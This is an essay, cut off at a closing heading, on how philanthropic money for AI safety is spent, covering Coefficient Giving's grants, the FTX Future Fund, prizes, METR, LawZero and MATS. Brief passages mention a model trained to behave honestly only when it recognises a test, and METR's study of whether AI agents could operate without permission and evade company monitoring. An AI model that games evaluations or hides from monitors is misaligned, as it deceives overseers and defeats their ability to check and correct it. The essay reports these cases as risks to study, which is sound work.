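A group can use a larger grant to hire more people, but it can also pay its staff better, buy more compute or build up a reserve. A longer grant helps it make job offers it can honour, which makes recruitment easier because a researcher is unlikely to leave a secure post for one with eight months of funding. Coefficient now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for more money, particularly for compute and salaries.

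Epoch, for example, will receive $68 million from Coefficient over three years, or nearly $23 million a year. Coefficient says this is more than double its support over the previous four years, so it previously gave less than $8.5 million a year on average. The annual rate has risen at least about 2.7 times, which fits Epoch's plan to roughly triple its capacity. FAR.AI, which received over $30 million in commitments during 2025, also plans to expand its research and its work to bring people into the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

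Redwood has grown even faster. In 2021, when it was a new organisation, Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to it totalling $9.42 million. Open Philanthropy recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months in 2022, or about $7 million a year, and added $5.3 million in 2023. Stan reported in September 2026 that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant, but Coefficient itself announced more than $70 million over two years. The smaller figure may be roughly one year of that money, though neither Stan nor Coefficient says so.

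At $35 million a year, the new grant is about five times the 2022 rate and would pay for nearly 90 people at $400,000 each. Coefficient says only that the money will help Redwood expand its work, and gives no breakdown between staff, pay and compute. It is too early to tell how much of the money Redwood can use well.

More money stops expanding a group's work when the group can't find enough good people or projects. For example, a group of 50 people might cost $20 million a year. If a donor raises its income to $30 million a year but the group finds only ten people worth hiring, at a cost of $4 million a year, it can save the other $6 million. After two years it has a reserve of six months' running costs. From then on it must spend the surplus on something else, such as weaker recruits, higher pay or projects it had rejected.

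Leaving that choice to the group can make sense, because it may know its subject better than any grantmaker. Berger warns against treating grantees almost like subcontractors. But a research group compares its projects with one another, and rarely with what another organisation could do. If its best remaining idea is half as good as the donor's next-best grant, the $6 million does as much good as $3 million would have done elsewhere.

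A donor can reduce the waste by asking the group in advance what it would do with several different sums, as Coefficient does, and by paying the second half of the grant only if the group meets its hiring plans. Both precautions take evaluators' time, so they make more sense for a $70 million grant than for a $300,000 one.

### One donor's share of the field

A large grant can also leave a group dependent on one donor. Coefficient accounts for about 72 per cent of the 2025 funding in Manifund's figures and a little over half of the expected total for 2026. Good Ventures' share is somewhat smaller, because Coefficient also directs other donors' money. A rough estimate from early 2025 still put Good Ventures alone at more than half of all philanthropic AI safety funding. Good Ventures often supplied around 80 per cent of a group's budget.

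Good Ventures has stopped funding several categories, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on whether AI systems could be sentient, and groups linked to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, lists further gaps, including political campaigns, research that falls below the funding bar, and more than 20 think tanks outside the US that may not want to seem influenced by an American donor. A rough guess at the time was that groups in the neglected categories had access to only a quarter of philanthropic money.

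Coefficient attributes these choices partly to Good Ventures' preferences. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, a staff member says Good Ventures doesn't consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy work. The limits are fuzzy and may change, and Coefficient regularly recommends such work to other donors. Good Ventures has also found that being by far the largest funder of a field takes time and energy, so Coefficient sets a higher bar for grants that would demand much of its attention.

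Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives other reasons for wanting more donors. Policy groups are more persuasive when their money comes from people who share their politics or live in their region. Other donors can also make up for Coefficient's blind spots. For example, the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund backed technical work when Coefficient was too slow to do so. Finally, the paper argues that the whole field needs more money, since climate philanthropy is about 20 times as large. That comparison is weak, because a larger budget for climate work doesn't show what the next dollar would do in AI safety.

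For these reasons, Coefficient says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The claim is plausible when Good Ventures won't fund excellent work at all. But Coefficient is an adviser seeking donors, and it hasn't published the calculation. The figure also compares selected opportunities with the last dollar Good Ventures spends, so it doesn't mean outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good on average.

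Part of the advantage comes from limits that grantees set themselves. Many want Good Ventures to supply only a minority of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept about one more from Good Ventures. This matching dollar adds only the difference between the good it does at the group and the good it would have done elsewhere. If a dollar does 1.5 units of good at the group and 1 unit at Good Ventures' margin, the two dollars together do 3 units. Good Ventures' dollar would have done 1 unit anyway, so the outside donor has added 2 rather than 3. If the group is no better than Good Ventures' other options, the outside donor adds only 1 unit, all of it from their own dollar.

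The advantage would also shrink as new donors funded the neglected work. Suppose this work receives $100 million a year and the next dollar there does three times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. On the logarithmic curve, a new donor could add $200 million a year, tripling spending to $300 million, before the advantage disappeared. If the next dollar initially did twice as much good, the donor could add $100 million a year, and if it did five times as much, $400 million. These sums are large enough to matter to a billion-dollar donor, but they depend on the assumed $100 million in existing spending.

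A donor who asks Coefficient for recommendations can fund work that Good Ventures prefers not to fund, but still relies on the judgement of Coefficient's staff. To catch what those staff miss, the donor needs separate evaluators, preferably from outside the existing 30 to 60 so that they aren't taken from another funder. Three evaluators would cost about $1.2 million a year.

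## The FTX Future Fund: delegating grants to many people

A funder can find evaluators outside the existing pool by giving budgets to people who don't make grants for a living. The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than a hundred such people in 2022. It paid for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety, mostly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund launched in February, hoping to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and stopped in November, when FTX went bankrupt.

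### Spending $210 million in six months

The Future Fund made grants in three ways. Anyone could apply to its open call during a three-week window, staff funded projects they already knew about, and regrantors made grants from budgets the fund gave them. The fund's June 2022 update covers roughly the first three and a half months.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Total ($ millions) | Average ($) |
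|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | 26 | 377,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | 73 | 2,920,000 |
| All, as reported | 262 | 132 | 504,000 |

*The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (ChainCatcher, 2022) reports that staff had committed more than $160 million and regrantors more than $50 million by 1 September. Together, that is a rate of about $420 million a year.

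AI received $20 million of the June total, less than either biosecurity or effective altruism groups. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth about $11 million, so they mattered more to AI safety than to the fund as a whole.

The fund received more than 1,700 applications to its open call and accepted 4 per cent. It decided on most applications within about two weeks, but around 12 per cent took longer. The team spent about twice as much time on the call as it had hoped, much of it on borderline cases. The first reader gave about 340 applications at least 6 out of 10, and these led to roughly 61 of the 69 grants. About 390 more scored between 4 and 6 and led to only a handful of grants. The fund could have saved many hours by rejecting that middle group immediately, though it would have lost a few grants it wanted to make.

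The call also attracted fewer new founders than the fund had hoped. Most of the good applications came from people already working in the fund's areas or involved in effective altruism. One reader of the update pointed out that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal, so the result is weak evidence about whom a longer call would attract.

Staff-led grants were a good use of the team's time, but the fund expected other donors to support most of the best ones anyway. Two of the largest went to Longview ($15 million) and the Centre for Effective Altruism (about $14 million), which were already well known to funders. Staff-led grants moved the most money, $73 million, but probably added much less than that to what the recipients would have raised anyway.

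### What the regrantors added

The Future Fund started its regranting programme with 21 regrantors and expanded it to more than 100 in April 2022 (Future Fund, 2022). Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with most near the bottom of that range, and unspent money expired after about six months. A regrantor looked for a promising person or project, discussed the plan with them and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and the fund then paid the recipient. The fund also paid regrantors based on the quantity and quality of their grants, and part of that payment depended on whether the fund later supported the same projects itself.

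This speed sometimes changed what people did next. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered to fund the student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, before Leach had to answer a law firm's job offer.

Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. The fund wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the projects, but it would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, on its own judgement. The regrantors therefore contributed mainly by finding projects, and less often by backing ones that staff would have rejected.

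If so, a funder might get most of the benefit from scouts who recommend grants but have no budgets. The fund also recruited more than 50 such scouts, and partly randomised who became a scout and who got a budget. This could have been a good experiment, but the June update doesn't compare the two groups.

Delegation meant the fund could give away perhaps $100 million more a year, which is useful but far short of a billion. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had used their whole budgets and received more. The fund had set aside over $100 million for the trial, and by 1 September, with a month to go, regrantors had promised only about half of it.

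The fund made these judgements itself, before most projects had produced anything. It planned a systematic review for October, but soon had no money or staff.

### What the collapse did to grantees

Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and the rest of the fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). They wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

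Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate at Cambridge in October 2022 relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund hadn't paid by November. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money, and he left the next day.

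Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, even though they had done nothing wrong and many had spent it. When a company goes bankrupt, US law can force people it paid beforehand to give the money back so that its creditors can share it. Lawyers call this a clawback.

FTX's new managers listed more than 1,200 charitable gifts and pursued the largest first. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* reports a court examiner's finding that the managers recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing. They decided that the smallest gifts would cost more to pursue than they were worth, although some people with grants under $50,000 still received demands for repayment.

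The largest repayment with a published figure came from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Its *EV updates* puts the repayment at $26.8 million, equal to everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022. GiveWell had already passed $1.5 million of FTX money on to other charities, and returned $625,000 from its own funds.

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had received about $4 million and spent nearly all of it. Its head, Habryka, says he offered a large part of the organisation's remaining assets, but the FTX estate refused and sued. In October 2023 the estate also sought records of payments to the Center for AI Safety, as PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Grantees who had neither settled nor been sued could still face new claims until the US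 deadline passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*.

People who had changed careers were in trouble even if nobody asked them to return money. The fund had made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, and others had left jobs to start organisations because money seemed plentiful. One commentator guesses that hundreds of people made sacrifices they would regret without FTX's money.

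Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX and invited grantees affected by FTX's collapse to apply for funding. But it warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it would judge them by its usual standard and expected to raise its bar for funding. Many grantees were therefore competing for less money than when they had made their plans. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individuals change careers again, enough for 25 people at about $30,000 each.

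### Which lessons the collapse supports

Fraud destroyed the fund, so its collapse is not evidence that 72 hours is too short to approve a grant. Kettnaker's case shows that a quick promise can hurt someone if payment is slow. A funder in a hurry should pay before the recipient gives up a job or starts a degree. However, early payment did not protect grantees from clawbacks, since the estate pursued transfers made to Lightcone as early as March.

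The collapse is also weak evidence about whether the regrantors chose well. They brought many points of view to the fund's decisions, but they all depended on the same fortune, and adding more regrantors would not have changed that. Effective Ventures drew a similar conclusion about organisations, and decided to turn its projects into separate legal entities so that trouble at one wouldn't threaten the rest.

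The Future Fund never disclosed its endowment, so grantees couldn't tell whether it had the money to pay them. The most useful precaution would be for a donor whose wealth is in cryptocurrency, or today in AI shares, to hold the full cost of each grant as cash in a separate charity. Applicants could ask for evidence that the cash is there before they hire anyone.

### Combining the judgement of several evaluators

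Manifund uses a more public form of regranting. An applicant posts a proposal and budget on Manifund's website. A regrantor can then commit part of their own budget, usually with a written explanation, and other donors can add to it. Manifund checks that the grant is legal and charitable, then pays. The written explanations let small donors see what a regrantor thought of a project, but the sums are modest, as in the $1 million grantmaking.ai round.

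The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several evaluators to judge the same applications, using software that Lightcone Infrastructure wrote. Each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with its first dollars, its next dollars and so on. The software then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time allocating a slice of money to the applicant that evaluator thinks would do the most good with it. Extra money usually does less good as an applicant receives more, so other applicants overtake it. The evaluators discuss the result and revise their estimates, and the donors make the final decision.

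Suppose two evaluators each have $200,000 to award in slices of $100,000. Each cell below gives the value of an applicant's first slice, followed by the value of its second.

| | Group X | Group Y | Group Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 10, 8 | 6, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Second evaluator | 0, 0 | 6, 5 | 10, 8 |
| Average | 5, 4 | 6, 5 | 5, 4 |
| Award by average score | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
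| Award by taking turns | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

Averaging favours Y, which both evaluators moderately like, while taking turns favours projects that one evaluator thinks are excellent. Taking turns suits a field where experts disagree about which research matters, because an unusual project needs only one strong supporter. It also lets one badly mistaken evaluator fund a bad project, so the discussion and the donors' final check are important.

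Granted AI, a grant-listing site, puts the 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million or more. Most of that is for the main round, and separate rounds cover climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The process makes better use of evaluators' opinions, but they still have to read the applications, and Zvi found that even diligent evaluators run out of time.

### Paying for results

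A 2026 proposal argues that hiring more grantmakers won't be enough, because someone must investigate each applicant before paying, so ten times as many grants need roughly ten times as much work. Its author would put a large share of new AI wealth into prizes and other payments for results, so that sponsors don't have to choose among applicants in advance. Manifund (2025) adds that grants cover what a project costs rather than what it is worth, and are often slow and restrictive.

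The argument holds for small grants to unfamiliar people. Of the Future Fund's first 262 grants, 119 were below $50,000 and totalled $2 million. At that average size, spending $100 million would take about 6,000 grants. But 41 grants of at least $500,000 totalled $109 million. Larger grants avoid the limit, as Coefficient's did in 2026, but they leave out many new people.

The proposal also recommends copying Y Combinator, an investor that gives start-ups $500,000 each on standard terms. A batch of 300 start-ups receives $150 million in total, about as much as Coefficient's three technical investigators awarded in 2025. Y Combinator is therefore a better model for making many small bets than for distributing a large sum with few staff. It also learns from the market which of its bets failed, and AI safety has no equivalent signal.

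The sponsor of a prize describes a result, chooses a test for it and sets a deadline. Teams pay for their own attempts, and the sponsor pays only if one passes. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams spent more than $100 million in total trying to win it, and one succeeded in 2004.

Most of the teams' spending, which supporters count as extra money for the field, paid for attempts that lost. This can be worthwhile if the teams bring in engineers from elsewhere or learn something useful. In AI safety, a large prize could instead draw scarce senior researchers into competing attempts at one problem when they would have done more good on different problems.

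An advance market commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't yet exist. The sponsor publishes a specification and agrees to add to the price that early customers pay. This gives producers a reason to develop the product and increase production. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. Three vaccines had qualified by 2020, and more than 150 million children had received one. The 2026 proposal suggests a similar promise for tools to audit AI systems, with AI companies as the customers.

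Both methods depend on a good test. Judges can see whether a craft has reached space, and regulators know how to test a vaccine, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI system is safe. Suppose a sponsor offers $100 million for a method that stops a model from deceiving people in a set of tests. A team could win by training the model to recognise tests and behave honestly only during them, in which case the sponsor would have paid for better concealment. Secret tests would help, but experts would have to write and replace them, which would require some of the labour that the prize was meant to save. A commitment to buy auditing tools has a similar weakness, because AI companies may prefer whichever qualifying tool finds the fewest problems.

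Payment for results makes more sense for narrow tasks with answers that others can check, such as reproducing a paper's main finding or proving that software meets its specification. The 2026 proposal suggests awards of $50,000 to $500,000 for such tasks. On a smaller scale, a Future Fund regrantor put $50,000 towards prizes for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks. Organisers can score such a contest accurately if they planted the behaviour themselves, although a winning method might miss behaviour that arises by accident. A hundred awards of $500,000 would cost $50 million, and someone would have to design a good test for each.

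Prize participants are paid only after they do the work, so they also risk going unpaid, as happened to Future Fund grantees. A donor who offers five prizes of $100 million, each with a one in five chance of being won, expects to pay $100 million but might owe $500 million. If the donor keeps that money in volatile shares, a team could win and still receive nothing. An independent body should hold enough cash to pay every prize.

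### Several layers of funders

Another recent proposal combines these methods. Small, fast grants would go to individuals with untested ideas, and regrantors with specialist knowledge would fund work in their own fields. Successful projects could get larger grants in stages. Prizes would pay for results that are easy to specify. Funders would also publish their reasons and what they learned from failures. The author worries that one large fund would make the same mistakes everywhere, and that thousands of separate donors would force applicants to spend their time explaining themselves.

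The Future Fund already had several of these layers, and payments from all of them stopped at once. The proposal would therefore make the field more secure only if different donors funded different layers, or at least if each layer's money were held in a separate account. It would also divide the budget very unevenly, because small grants would use little of a billion dollars, though they could help identify projects that later deserve much more.

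Easy funding also attracts people who mainly want the money. The Future Fund's open call asked for projects that could grow very large, and some applicants requested tens or hundreds of millions of dollars at the start. Many others stretched their existing plans to fit the fund's interests. The fund rejected 96 per cent of applications, so these requests mainly took up staff time. A funder under pressure to spend a fixed sum by the end of the year might approve far more such requests.

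Regrantors face a more personal version of this problem, because friends and strangers have a reason to flatter them. The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret, which limited the flattery but made favouritism harder to spot and left outsiders with nobody to approach. One reader of its update suggested that regrantors publish anonymous descriptions of what they wanted to fund, with an application form.

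Paying in stages reduces the cost of a bad choice. A funder could give each of 20 projects $500,000 and then another $9.5 million to the best four, for a total of $48 million. Paying all 20 the full $10 million at once would cost $200 million. But someone would have to decide which four had done best, and the groups would find it harder to recruit while they waited for the decision.

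## METR and LawZero: founding new research organisations

Paying in stages suits small projects, but a research organisation has to hire people long before it can show results. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, began as a small team inside another nonprofit and raised most of its money after it had a track record. LawZero, a Montreal laboratory trying to build AI that is safe by design, instead started with nearly $30 million, largely because of its founder's reputation.

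In 2026 METR had about 35 staff and LawZero about 30. A billion-dollar funder would need many groups of that size, so it matters how quickly they can be started and what delays their founding.

### METR: a spin-off

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit led by Paul Christiano. According to Intellispect, which compiles data on nonprofits, ARC had 8 staff and spent $1.4 million that year, and Barnes's team accounted for only part of that. The team was doing useful work within about a year, testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023.

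Donors soon began to support the team directly. The database Cause IQ lists $1.85 million from Founders Pledge to the team. In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, ending what METR called its "incubation period" there.

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filings. Its year-end net assets equalled that year's surplus, so the new charity must have started 2024 with no net assets. ARC made a single grant in 2024, of $4.5 million, according to the database Grantable. METR probably received it, in which case a third of its income that year came from ARC, its former parent.

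METR's first really large sum came in October 2024, when the team was about two years old. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists who pool their giving, as part of a $38 million project with the research institute RAND.

METR's best-known result, published in March 2025, is that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. In May 2026 it published a study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't hide a large operation from an active investigation. For that study, one METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for weeks, posing as a misbehaving AI system to test the company's monitoring software.

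METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million altogether. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR then secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, nearly five times that total.

### LawZero: a famous founder and a large first sum

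Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal whose work helped create modern AI, launched LawZero in June 2025. *AI godfather Yoshua Bengio says current AI models are showing dangerous behaviors* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as his response to signs of deception and self-preservation in existing models. Most AI companies are building agents, which pursue goals and take actions, but LawZero wants to build a "Scientist AI" that would estimate what is likely to be true without having goals of its own. The World Economic Forum lists supervising AI agents among the possible uses of Scientist AI.

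LawZero had 15 researchers when it launched (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. According to The Decoder, Bengio chose a nonprofit to protect the research from commercial and political pressure, because he doubts that companies such as OpenAI will stick to their original missions.

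Recruiting 15 researchers takes time, but LawZero had the support of an established institution, much as METR had ARC's. Its operating partner is Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, and he had spent decades training the sort of people LawZero needed. The bigger difference between the two organisations is that LawZero started with enough money for several years. At $400,000 per person per year, $30 million would support 15 people for five years or 30 people for two and a half, though training its own AI models could use up the money much faster.

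In January 2026, only seven months after the launch, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks and that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin". A founder's confidence in his own idea is weak evidence that it works. LawZero still has to show that a system without goals can be useful enough for people to choose it over agents, or reliable enough to supervise them. METR had an easier task because it could publish a measurement as soon as it had one.

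### Growth and its limits

| | METR | LawZero |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2022, as a team at ARC | June 2025 |
| Early money | Part of ARC's $1.4 million budget in 2022 | Nearly $30 million |
| Staff | At least 22 in 2024; about 35 in September 2026 | 15 researchers at launch; about 30 employees in 2026 |
| Yearly growth in staff | At most about 25% | Up to about 100% |
| Yearly spending | $8.2 million in 2024; about $14 million in 2026 | About $6 million at launch; about $12 million in 2026 |
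| Yearly growth in spending | About 30% | Up to about 100% |

Several of these figures are estimates. METR paid about $4.1 million in salaries in 2024, and the 11 paid people named in its filing averaged $189,000. If the others earned no more than that on average, METR had at least 22 people. Its 2026 spending and both of LawZero's figures are based on $400,000 a person. LawZero's growth rate is probably overstated, because the count at launch includes only researchers.

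METR's early growth was faster than it appears in the table. Excluding ARC's grant, ARC and METR together spent $1.4 million in 2022, $6.3 million in 2023 and $12.8 million in 2024. Their combined spending grew to about four and a half times its previous level in 2023 and doubled in 2024. After that, METR's growth slowed while much more money became available.

In a fundraising post before the latest commitments, Elizabeth Barnes wrote that METR's central constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers. Money also mattered to some degree, because METR had to compete with AI companies' rising pay. In 2026, when METR had far more money, she told Business Insider that the problem was talent rather than money. Money probably held METR back at first, then stopped being the main limit.

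Some of the new money has gone into higher pay, as Goolsbee's work on government research would predict. The highest salary in METR's 2024 filing was about $244,000. METR's December 2025 job advertisement, *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, offered up to $450,000, and by September 2026 the top figure was $503,000. If the average cost of a METR employee rose from $400,000 to $600,000, the same 35 people would cost $21 million a year instead of $14 million.

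METR's growth can also take staff from other safety groups. Its staff page lists Ryan Greenblatt, previously of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, who used to make technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy. They may well do more good at METR, but a funder would be wrong to count them as two new people in the field.

METR's management seems to have taken time to settle. According to METR's blog, Barnes moved to head of research in April 2024 and Emma Abele became executive director. By 2026 Barnes was chief executive. METR also hired an experienced chief operating officer in spring 2026, four years after the team began. A founder who is also one of the best researchers has to give up either research or management to do the other properly, and a funder can help by paying for a good manager early.

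METR's work also depends on AI companies' willingness to give it access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team of six the same access as its own employees. The resulting study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions about risk. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi approves of all four choices but argues that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

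A funder can't buy this kind of trust for a new group, but the group can earn it in less than four years. Transluce and Goodfire, for example, both began in 2024. LawZero doesn't need the companies' permission, so its pace depends more on its research results and on how much computing it can afford.

### Four ways to create an organisation

A funder can approach a possible founder directly. Coefficient does this when it identifies a gap and looks for someone to fill it. The approach makes most sense when the right person already has a reputation and a plan, as Bengio did. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* proposes doing this on a much larger scale through a "venture studio", a fund that researches an idea, finds founders for it and works closely with them as they start. It cites Sutter Hill, an investment firm that invested $3.1 billion in 2021, as evidence that a studio can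 handle billions.

An investor can put $100 million into a young company once customers are buying its product, but few research nonprofits could ever use that much. Pathways AI would set up some of the new organisations as companies, because companies can raise money from investors and recruit more easily. That could suit a group that sells security software, but it suits evaluators such as METR less well, because METR refuses payment from AI companies to stay independent of them.

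Backing a spin-off is less risky. ARC gave Barnes's team a legal home and access to donors while it was still unproven, and funders could watch it work before it became independent. If the team had failed, some of its members could probably have stayed at ARC. But spin-offs are rare. If each of the 68 technical organisations in the 2025 count produced one every ten years, the field would gain about seven a year.

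An incubator recruits people who don't yet have an organisation, helps them form teams and gives them their first funding. *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* names two that start charities, Ambitious Impact and the School for Moral Ambition, and calls for many more. It doesn't report how many of their charities are still operating, which is what a funder most needs to know. If an incubator spends $10 million to start 20 teams and ten are still operating after three years, each surviving team has cost $1 million; if only two are, each has cost $5 million. Even $5 million is well below one year of METR's budget, so a high failure rate would be acceptable if the surviving teams were good. But that figure excludes the time of the people on the 18 failed teams, some of whom might have done more good at an existing group.

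The remaining option, which can be combined with any of the others, is to commit several years of funding at the start. The strongest argument for it is that a one-year grant can come up for renewal before the funder has much to judge. Applicants often wait three to six months for a decision, so a founder with a one-year grant has to apply for the next one after six to nine months. LawZero was seven months old when Bengio described his new research, and METR's best-known result came more than two years after the team began.

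A funder can make a long commitment and pay it in instalments. Coefficient's three-year grant to Epoch appears to work this way, since Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the grant's total. The recipient can then offer people longer contracts if it trusts the funder to keep paying. After the FTX collapse, some recipients will reasonably want the unpaid balance held in a separate account.

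### Are founders the scarcest input?

Pathways AI thinks a shortage of founders and good managers would hold back any attempt to start enough organisations. *Philanthropy Needs Ambitious Projects Immediately* similarly argues that the world has nowhere near enough good organisations to use the new giving it forecasts, about $50 billion a year across all causes.

One reader replied that most of this money hasn't arrived, and that starting an organisation without funding is very hard. The reader's example was Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small group that was barely getting by. Other people who want faster giving point out that the best potential founders already have jobs. Leaving those jobs is a gamble because so few funders can credibly promise further support.

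METR and LawZero fit the second view better than they might seem to, though they don't settle the matter. Barnes started with little money of her own to spend, but ARC employed her team while it became established. Bengio had nearly $30 million and a university post. Neither had to leave a secure position and hire people on a one-year grant. A senior researcher at an AI company who wants to start an organisation usually has neither an existing one to host the team nor funding on Bengio's scale, and we don't see the organisations that such people decided not to found.

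METR's trouble with hiring shows that experienced researchers are scarce, even for a well-funded and respected organisation. It is weaker evidence for a shortage of founders than it looks, because some of those researchers might prefer to start their own organisation.

Guaranteeing several years of funding costs more, because the funder also has to keep paying groups that turn out badly. Suppose 30 founders would accept one-year grants of $1 million, and the funder renews the better half for two more years. That costs $60 million and leaves 15 good organisations. If the funder guarantees three years at the same rate, 50 founders might come forward, at a cost of $150 million. If half of them do well, the funder has 25 good organisations. Each of the ten extra organisations has cost $9 million, which is reasonable for another METR but too much for a group that never grows beyond five people.

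Nobody knows whether a funding guarantee would attract two more founders or 20. A funder could test this by randomly offering promising candidates either one or three years of funding, then comparing how many in each group leave their jobs. With 20 candidates in each group, the result would be rough but still better evidence than the anecdotes both sides now rely on.

The evidence suggests, though not firmly enough to base a budget on, that secure funding would lead more people to found organisations. Many of them, however, would come from the same small pool that existing groups recruit from. METR's new staff in spring 2026, for example, included someone who had already founded a nonprofit. That person could strengthen METR or start another organisation, but would struggle to do both at once. Multi-year funding therefore adds most when it attracts people from outside AI safety.

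### How many METRs a billion dollars would fund

| Yearly cost of one organisation | Basis | Number for $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $8.2 million | METR's spending in 2024 | 121 |
| $14 million | 35 people at $400,000 each | 71 |
| $24 million | METR's $71 million spread over three years | 42 |

The middle figure would roughly double the number of technical AI safety organisations in the 2025 count. It would take years to reach, because new groups start small. Suppose each one spends $2 million in its first year, then raises its spending by $3 million a year, reaching $14 million in its fifth. A funder that started ten a year would spend only $400 million in year five, even if none failed. To reach $1 billion by then, it would have to start 25 a year, or about 48 a year if half of each year's groups closed after 12 months.

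The new organisations couldn't all do what METR does, either. If five leading AI companies each hosted four outside teams of six, the teams would employ 120 people and cost about $48 million a year. Those teams may be much too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubts that six people can audit a leading AI company and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. But even teams ten times as large would cost $480 million a year, and each company would have to admit 240 outsiders. More than half of the billion would have to go to organisations that do other work.

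## MATS: training new safety researchers

Many of the people needed to staff dozens of new organisations would probably come through research fellowships, in which newcomers spend a few months on a project under an experienced mentor. The largest is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit that runs its programme in Berkeley and London. MATS lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors for its first full-scale cohort (*Summer 2022*) and 120 fellows and 100 mentors for the cohort four years later (*Summer 2026*).

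Most MATS alumni work in AI safety, and training a researcher costs much less than employing one for a year. But nobody has measured how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, and there may be too few senior researchers to supervise many more trainees.

### From application to first job

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data, reports that about 600 of them reached the mentors. Around 120, or about one applicant in 18, received offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list.

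Applicants first describe their background, answer some short questions and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI systems may then have to take standard tests of coding and research judgement. Applicants who pass these stages apply to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with their own research agenda. In the last stage, according to MATS, mentors often interview candidates or set them a work test, then rank the ones they want. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' own to decide who gets an offer.

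The research period lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps them plan the work and get past obstacles. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors in the stream led by Anthropic's staff pitch projects, and fellows try some for about a week before choosing. All fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end.

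Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which begins about two weeks later. In recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80 per cent of those who applied. After that, alumni look for jobs at safety nonprofits or AI companies, return to university or start organisations of their own.

### What a fellow costs

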